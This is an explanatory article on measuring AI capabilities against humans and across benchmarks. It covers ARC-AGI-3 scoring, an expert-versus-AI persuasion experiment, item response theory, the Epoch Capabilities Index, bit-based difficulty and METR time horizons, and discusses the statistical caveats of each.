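The typical failed attempt lasted about six minutes, so many people who failed had given up long before the time limit. A flat bonus of five dollars per game gives people a reason to skip the hard ones. ARC Prize found that some testers raced through the games looking for easy ones, and it excluded their sessions. The remaining results may still understate what people could have done with a stronger incentive.

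When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. Quite possibly, no one person could solve them all. ARC Prize considered only games that met this criterion, which removed games that people found too hard. This selection makes sense for ARC Prize's purpose of finding things that people do easily and machines do not. But a model would also score 100% in this sense if someone selected only games that it could complete.

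### Counting a machine's moves against a person's

Most of the ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the machine takes. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the machine's number of actions. The level score is then

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

ARC Prize sets *h* to the median number of actions among testers who completed the level, using the higher value if there are two in the middle. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, gives the formula in this form. The equation in ARC Prize's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum.

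Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and an unfinished level scores zero. Here is an invented game with five levels and a human baseline of 20 actions on each:

| Level and weight | Machine's actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 before the cap) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
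| 4 | 25 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 6.61 out of a possible 15, so the machine scores 44% for the game. Without the squaring it would have scored 53%. Another rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so that a machine cannot make up for an unfinished level by being very quick on the others. The overall score is the average over all games.

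ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the model's score, because finishing the level after that many actions would earn it at most 4% for the level.

A typical person does not score 100% on this scale. Suppose someone needs twice the baseline number of actions on half the levels and half the baseline number on the rest. Their level scores are 0.25 and 1.15, which average 0.70 if the levels count equally. People who fail to finish a level get zero for it. Both effects help explain why OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored only 48%.

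With maximum effort and the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity". By score, "parity" understates the result, since the average tester is probably far below Astra. But the score counts only moves in the game, not the computing the model does between them. The games are also predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

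### From one group of people to everyone

Even a careful human baseline describes only the people who took the test. Suppose a sample of university students solves 60% of a set of problems on average, but people in general would solve only 10%. A model that solves 40% does worse than the students but much better than the average person.

The worldwide scale that Romero and colleagues propose is meant to make such results comparable. To build it, they collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources. These include TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, and ICAR, an open collection of reasoning tests. A language model rated how much each question demands of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge. In a separate step, a language model received the question, its correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test and their success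 rate. It then estimated the share of the world's population that would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. If that share is p, the difficulty level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale, originally 10.

Nobody can test a random sample of humanity on all these questions, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the language model the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked it to estimate the results of the full sample. On ICAR, the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while using the subgroup's own success rate unadjusted gave an error of about 7 points.

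On TIMSS it did not. The estimates were wrong by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at between about 0.5 and 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted success rates correlated at about 0.83. Romero and colleagues expect better models to close this gap, but they also found that the error grows with cultural distance. That is a serious weakness in a method for estimating how the whole world would do, so the worldwide figures are best treated as rough guesses.

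The recalibration showed that the original difficulty levels aren't comparable across abilities. Going up one level divides the estimated share of people who succeed by about 5 for knowledge, but by about 32 for the volume of material in a task. Of the people who succeed at a given level, about 1 in 130 would therefore succeed three levels higher for knowledge, and about 1 in 33,000 for volume.

For comprehension, about as many people succeeded at higher levels as at lower ones, and for social reasoning more people succeeded at higher levels, probably because there were too few hard questions. After making the scales comparable, Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

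### A contest with expert persuaders

Another way to compare people and machines is to have them compete at the same task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this for persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI. The researchers assigned partners at random and did not tell participants whether theirs was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

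The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. They also had good reason to try hard, because they were competing for prizes of up to £1,000 and a bonus for doing well relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
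|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI was still ahead when compared with the best person instead of the average. The researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately, using a method that pulls extreme results towards the average, and the strongest was 4 points behind the AI. Without this correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance alone.

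Forty-three debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically clear improvement, and the AI in the same study still shifted it by 4.1 points more.

The AI had a large advantage in length and speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The software also disabled pasting, to keep out AI-written text, and kept the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6.

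Hackenburg and colleagues think the volume of information explains most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

A campaign that uses an AI to send messages benefits from its speed and the length of its messages, so the unrestricted result is the relevant one for that purpose. When the AI was limited to the same number of words and the same time as a debater, it argued about as well as the debater in this experiment. It might do better with instructions written for short messages, since the researchers had it use a strategy built on providing information.

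The researchers also measured donations. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised average donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

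## Can scores on many tests be combined into one scale?

The results described so far come in different units, such as problems solved, moves used and points of opinion shifted. Percentages are hard to combine too, because 60% on FrontierMath takes far more skill than 60% on school arithmetic. And since tests saturate and new ones replace them, models released a few years apart may have no test in common. Exams for people pose a similar problem when their questions change from year to year. One solution is *item response theory*, which estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

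### From right answers to ability

An item is a single question. The theory assumes that each test-taker has a *latent ability*, which nobody can observe directly, and that the chance of a right answer rises with ability along an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
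- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance rises around that point.

Here are three invented questions:

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance at ability 0 | At ability 1 | At ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

B and C are equally difficult, but C is much better at separating people just above ability 1 from people just below it. C is useless for telling a person of ability 4 from a person of ability 5, since both would almost certainly get it right. A benchmark saturates for the same reason, when the models being compared would all get almost every question right.

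In practice, researchers have only the answers at first, and a program finds the abilities and item values that fit them best. Suppose the item values above are known. Of the three questions, Ana gets only A and B right, and Ben gets only A and C right. Both score 67%, but the best estimate of ability is about 0.7 for Ana and about 1.6 for Ben. A weak test-taker often gets B right by luck and rarely gets C right, so Ben's correct answer to C is better evidence of ability than Ana's to B.

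Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that averaging also rests on a theory of ability. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson estimated the abilities of seven small open models on eight tasks, both by accuracy alone and by a method that accounts for question difficulty. One Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, but the second method gave it a higher estimated ability on word categories because those questions were harder.

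The two methods rank the models in mostly the same order, as expected. When everyone answers the same questions and all the questions discriminate equally, the person with more right answers always gets the higher estimate. The order can change if some questions discriminate more than others, as they did for Ana and Ben, or if people answer different questions.

Both theories treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption, because rewording a question or changing the surrounding text can shift a model's performance systematically. They also show that an estimate can depend heavily on which abilities the researcher includes. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill that some tasks require, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly, although their answers were the same. The analysis now attributed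 part of their poor results on those tasks to weak world knowledge instead of weak social reasoning.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their method underlies the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The equation is

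score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which plays the part of discrimination. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. The method can work with so many gaps because some models have taken both old and new tests. In an invented example, all slopes are 1 and only one model has taken both tests:

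| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | 50% | – |
| From 2024 | 88% | 27% |
| From 2026 | – | 73% |

If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, the 2022 model has a capability of 0, because it scored 50%. The 2024 model has a capability of 2, because the logistic curve gives 88% for a model two units above a test. The 2024 model scored 27% on the new test, which puts that test one unit above the model, at 3. The 2026 model is one unit above the new test, at 4. The 2022 and 2026 models, which share no test, are therefore four units apart, and the equation predicts that the 2022 model would score about 5% on the new test.

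If the 2024 model's score on the new test were wrong, the error would carry over into the estimate of the 2026 model's capability. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that many scores link the models and benchmarks on the scale. Their program then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to make the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

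The published index uses different fixed points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer way of fitting the data that also produces margins of error. Those two models have no margin, and every other model's margin shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

One number per model reproduces the benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report that the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average, although the program was fitted to those same scores. They also compared their capability estimates with an outside measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This measure is based on how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of those task lengths.

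The index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Many scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses, and the selection of benchmarks probably favours mathematics and reasoning. Very new benchmarks may look harder than they are, because nearly all their scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat. The choice of tests also determines their weights, and splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much.

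### Why 150 is not 15% more than 130

The equation uses only the difference between a capability and a difficulty, multiplied by a slope. One can therefore stretch the scale by any positive factor s and shift it by any amount t, as long as each slope is divided by s:

(α/s) · [(sC + t) − (sD + t)] = α(C − D)

In the example above, we could multiply the capabilities and difficulties by 10, add 100 to each, and divide the slopes by 10 without changing any predicted score. The models' capabilities would move from 0, 2 and 4 to 100, 120 and 140. The newest model's capability would then be 17% higher than the middle model's instead of twice as high, but the prediction for the new test would still be 73%.

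The step from 130 to 150 has the same problem. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 35%. If the anchors were 30 and 50, the difference would be 67%. These percentages don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves".

The relative sizes of gaps between scores don't change when the scale is shifted or stretched. On the original scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and OpenAI's o1-mini is at 2.16, which is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It would be about halfway with any anchors, so the ECI is an interval scale, like Celsius. Epoch AI adds that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

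Even the equal steps depend on a convention, though. If we relabel every capability C as c = e^C and every difficulty D as d = e^D, the same curve becomes c^α / (c^α + d^α). Its predictions are the same, but capabilities of 0, 2 and 4 become about 1, 7.4 and 55, so two equal steps are now very unequal. The logistic form is convenient because each step of a given size multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, but nothing in the scores proves that multiplying the odds by the same factor always represents the same gain in capability.

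The test-takers in Ho and colleagues' data are all AI models, so the official scale has no human level. People could be placed on it if they took enough of the same benchmarks, and at least one unofficial extension has added human groups of different skill levels. But the equation allows each benchmark only one difficulty, and some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse.

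### One general ability or several?

A single score makes most sense if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, and they usually do. Epoch AI ranked the models on each benchmark and measured how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

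Researchers look for the pattern behind such correlations with *factor analysis* or the related *principal component analysis*. Both replace many scores with a few combined scores that preserve as much of the variation as possible. If one combined score captures most of the variation, researchers call it a general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension in the data behind the ECI. The next component was "Claudiness", which Ho and colleagues describe as being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models.

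They saw the same pattern in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for particular domains. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability.

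Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor across language models, while a 2023 study by Burnell and others found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few components explain much of the variation, and that within some families of models those components rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

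The *ADELE technical blog* interprets the conflict between findings of one factor and three as a sign that the studies did not meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers nearly all the relevant abilities, because factor analysis can't find a separate ability that none of the tests measure. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

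### Correlations among models and among people

Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Models' scores show similar correlations, but the causes may be different. One likely cause is that models improve over time. Suppose two models from 2023 score 20% and 30% on a coding test and 30% and 20% on a vision test, and two from 2025 score 70% and 80% on coding and 80% and 70% on vision. Within each year, the better coder is worse at vision, a correlation of −1. Across all four models, the correlation is +0.92 because the newer models are better at both.

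Epoch AI cautions that its correlations are higher for benchmarks that span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Progress shared across tasks is real, and an index meant to follow it over several years should capture it. But the high correlations don't show that a model unusually good at coding for its year will also be unusually good at vision.

Many models are adapted copies of a few originals, and developers often train them on similar text and try to raise their scores on the same tests. The models are therefore not independent of one another, and a large sample doesn't fix this by itself. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) study more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and argue that overall scores on such leaderboards contain a lot of measurement noise, which makes it unclear when a ranking reflects a real difference.

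A general factor is also a poor measure of how broad an ability is. It describes how test-takers differ from each other, so a skill they all have, or all lack, contributes nothing to it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, so across those two models memory storage cannot correlate with anything, however important it is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* distinguishes "general intelligence" in psychology, which refers to correlations between abilities, from claims about AGI, which often concern the number of abilities a system has. A group of models could have a very strong general factor and share the same large gaps, which supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning against reading a machine's test scores as one would a person's.

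### Rating what each question demands

Item response theory can estimate a question's difficulty only after test-takers have answered it, and it doesn't explain why the question is hard. Zhou and others introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels) in 2025 to address both limitations. A language model follows written guidelines to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, starting at 0 for no demand. Zhou and others then examined how the success rates of 15 language models fell as each demand rose. A model's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, so each model gets a profile of 18 numbers.

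Researchers can use the profile to predict results on new questions. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in medical knowledge and 5 in reasoning. It will probably fail a question that demands 4 in medical knowledge and 2 in reasoning, and probably pass one that demands 2 and 4, although both have the same average demand. Zhou and others trained a program to predict success from the ratings, using data from 63 tasks. It did better than programs that used the questions' text, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

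The ratings depend on a language model's judgement and on the wording of the guidelines. The levels also aren't comparable across abilities, as Romero and colleagues' recalibration showed, so averaging the 18 numbers would mix different units.

### Measuring difficulty in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents C-test ONE, a test that aims for a ratio scale, with a true zero. Each question shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. A question's difficulty is the amount of information, in bits, that someone would need to find the pattern.

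A bit corresponds to halving a probability. If a language model gives a phrase a one-in-eight chance of coming next, the phrase costs three bits. The difficulty of a question is

Kt = the smallest value of [cost of a hint, given the terms shown + log₂(number of tokens used)]

over all the hints that let a fixed *reference machine* continue the sequence correctly. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the second term measures the length of the computation. The formula comes from a method that tries all possible programs, giving more time to the shorter ones. The search takes at most about 2^Kt steps, and each extra bit doubles that limit.

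The procedure has four stages:

1. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash writes a rule in plain English, and repeated runs check that the rule always gives the same sequence.
2. The same model writes rival rules that fit the start of the sequence but continue it differently. If a rival is about as short as the true rule, more terms must be shown.
3. The reference machine, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, tries to continue the sequence with various hints. The cheapest hint that works sets the difficulty.
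4. Twelve other models see only the start of the sequence and answer three times each.

One sequence takes terms from Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week in turn: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday and so on. The 13 terms shown include only four tastes. Without help, the reference machine returned to "sweet" when the next term should have been "umami". With the hint "5 basic tastes", it answered correctly. The hint counts for 31.6 bits and the 1,184 tokens of computation for another 10.2, giving a total of 41.8 bits. The twelve models answered correctly in 14 of 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was also "sweet".

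Of 151 sequences, 51 passed every check. Among these, the correlation between difficulty in bits and the models' success was −0.79, so more models tended to fail on harder sequences. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. These abilities correlated at 0.87 with the ECI, but only ten models had an ECI score, and the 95% range is 0.53 to 0.97.

Simpler measures correlated with success nearly as strongly. The correlation was −0.68 for the length of the original rule in characters, and leaving out computing time changed the correlation for bits only from −0.79 to −0.78. With 51 sequences, Hernández-Orallo could not show that bits were better than most of the other complexity measures he tried. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference machine, only 32 sequences passed and the correlation weakened to −0.53.

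The test is meant to work beyond the current limits of AI, because a weak model can confirm an answer when given a hint that strong models don't get. On the fitted curve, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest sequence is at 380. But only ten sequences are above 190 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts. The margin of error on that result, 3% to 56%, includes rates well above a third. The sequences also draw mainly on Western culture. Gemini 3.6 Flash helped write the test it took, although Hernández-Orallo found little sign that it benefited.

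### What would "twice the bits" mean?

The fitted curves give GPT-5.6 Sol an ability of about 160 bits and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, about 77. On a ratio scale, this would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol has roughly twice the ability.

Such a statement needs a zero that isn't arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo checked this by measuring the twelve abilities with three reference machines. The results from different machines should be proportional if only the unit changes, and should also differ by a fixed amount if the zero moves. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, and the fixed amounts were between −3 and +7 bits, statistically indistinguishable from zero. He describes this as an empirical check on whether a ratio scale is possible, which was not one of his research questions. The fitted lines also depend partly on two very weak models with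 abilities near zero, and the margins of error are wider without them.

The check supports the scale's zero point, but it cannot show that twice as many bits means twice the ability. If two sets of abilities are proportional, their squares are too. A scale of squared bits would therefore pass the same check, and on it GPT-5.6 Sol would have about four times the ability of Flash-Lite rather than about twice.

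The argument for plain bits has to come from theory, which offers two ways to interpret them. One is that information adds up. If a pattern has two unrelated parts and each needs a 40-bit hint, the whole pattern needs a hint of about 80 bits, so a question with twice the bits has twice as much to discover. This gives the difficulty of a question a clear meaning. For a model, twice the bits means only that it succeeds half the time on patterns that need twice as much information.

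The other reading concerns the length of the search. Adding ten bits always makes the search about a thousand times longer, but the effect of doubling the bits depends on the starting point. Going from 10 to 20 bits makes the search about a thousand times longer, while going from 80 to 160 makes it about 10²⁴ times longer. Differences in bits therefore have a steadier meaning here than ratios.

Neither reading describes the work a model does. A search of 2^160 steps is far beyond any computer, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half the questions at that level, so it must find patterns in some other way. The figures in bits are also upper limits, because an untried hint with fewer bits might work. In the example of the stars and tastes, two such hints went untested, though they were unlikely to work because neither mentioned tastes.

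No human has taken C-test ONE, so nobody knows a person's ability in bits. If people did take it, their scores would measure only how well they continue sequences, and twice the bits would not mean doing twice as many jobs or doing the same jobs twice as fast.

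## What does it mean that an AI can do tasks of a given length?

METR's *time horizon* treats the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Hours are easier to picture than ECI points or bits, and the measure has become famous. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart of rising horizons for signs that the boom is accelerating or fading.

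METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses length because AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps by themselves, seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step. The time human experts took to complete a task was also a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed at it.

### From stopwatch to curve

METR arrives at a horizon in five steps:

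1. It assembles tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite that it introduced in January 2026 has 228. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 30 seconds at most, and none takes longer than 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.
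3. The model attempts each task six to eight times in a harness, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. Another program finds the curve that best relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time, and METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
5. To get a margin of error, METR draws many random samples from its own tasks and attempts, fits the curve again each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

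The curve, as METR (2026) writes it, is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- t is the time that a person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the logistic curve of item response theory again, except that task difficulty comes from how long people take and not from the models' results. Because the curve uses the logarithm of that time, going from five minutes to ten has the same effect on the odds of success as going from five hours to ten. Many of the tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

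### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Solving the equation for time gives the length of task at which the model succeeds with any probability p:

t = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so 27 = 289 · (1/4)^(1/β). Taking logarithms gives 1/β = ln(289/27) / ln 4 ≈ 1.71, and β is about 0.585. With this slope, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. The rest of the curve follows:

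| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The first and last rows are not believable. The last row gives 52 hours, but no task in the suite is that long. The first row gives a 99% horizon of seven seconds. One of the method's main authors explains in METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would succeed on only 98% of them, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. The formula gives seven seconds only because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit the easy tasks and the hard ones separately.

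Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. METR showed this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by altering its record so that every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes was a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. In the real record, a few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

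A gentle slope also makes the horizon very sensitive to the success rate. With the same slope, Opus 4.5's horizon would have doubled if it had succeeded on 60% of tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes instead of 50%, and halved if it had succeeded on 40%. This sensitivity helps explain why METR's 95% range for the model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The method's author writes that he has no idea whether the "true" horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

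### Common misreadings

A horizon of five hours refers to tasks that take people five hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every five-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again after a failure will therefore help on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those it always fails.

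A task must also be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

Horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, so a software horizon can't be applied to jobs in general. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes for operating a computer this way. The method's author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real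 world is about two minutes.

In some collections of tasks, length may not predict success at all. SWE-Lancer is a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. OpenAI found that price was unrelated to models' success, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why. This problem is more basic than any margin of error, because a time horizon means little where human time is a poor predictor of which tasks models can do.

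A model whose time horizon has doubled can't necessarily take over twice as much work, even though time has a true zero, which makes an eight-hour task twice as long as a four-hour one. A METR author points out that even if such a model needs a person to step in half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret, because people usually do projects of that length together, with advice from a manager, while the tasks in METR's suite are all self-contained. A "three-year horizon" could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback or one who gets none, and no task in the suite distinguishes the two.

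### From seven months to three

METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed the best models' horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, in which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
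|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Every new figure lies within the old margin of error. But the old models moved down and the new ones up, which makes the trend steeper. How steep depends on where it starts:

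| Trend begins in | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times a year) | 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10 times a year) | 89 days (17 times a year) |

The figures for 2019 agree partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their original results. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly from the old ones in difficulty for models, and so follow a slightly different trend. In both suites, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. But the estimated growth in a year is tenfold with one suite and seventeenfold with the other, a difference that comes from a change METR made to improve the quality of the tasks.

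In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep slopes and so made every curve a little too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. Opus 4.6 then had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range as 5 to 66 hours.

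In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model had nearly reached the limit of what the task suite could measure, and beyond that limit the estimated time horizon depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on any result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied to people who thought Mythos had "broken" the graph. He argued that the suite is exhausted only at the 50% level and still has plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, because Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the range of task lengths in the suite. At 95%, models have room to improve, but the suite can hardly measure that improvement, for the same reasons that rule out a 99% horizon.

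### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus's broader complaint is that 50% is a low bar. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. METR's author partly agrees, writing that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot.

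METR defends using 50% on statistical grounds. Each attempt near the middle of the curve gives a good deal of information about where the curve lies, while a handful of broken tasks can determine the result near the top. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

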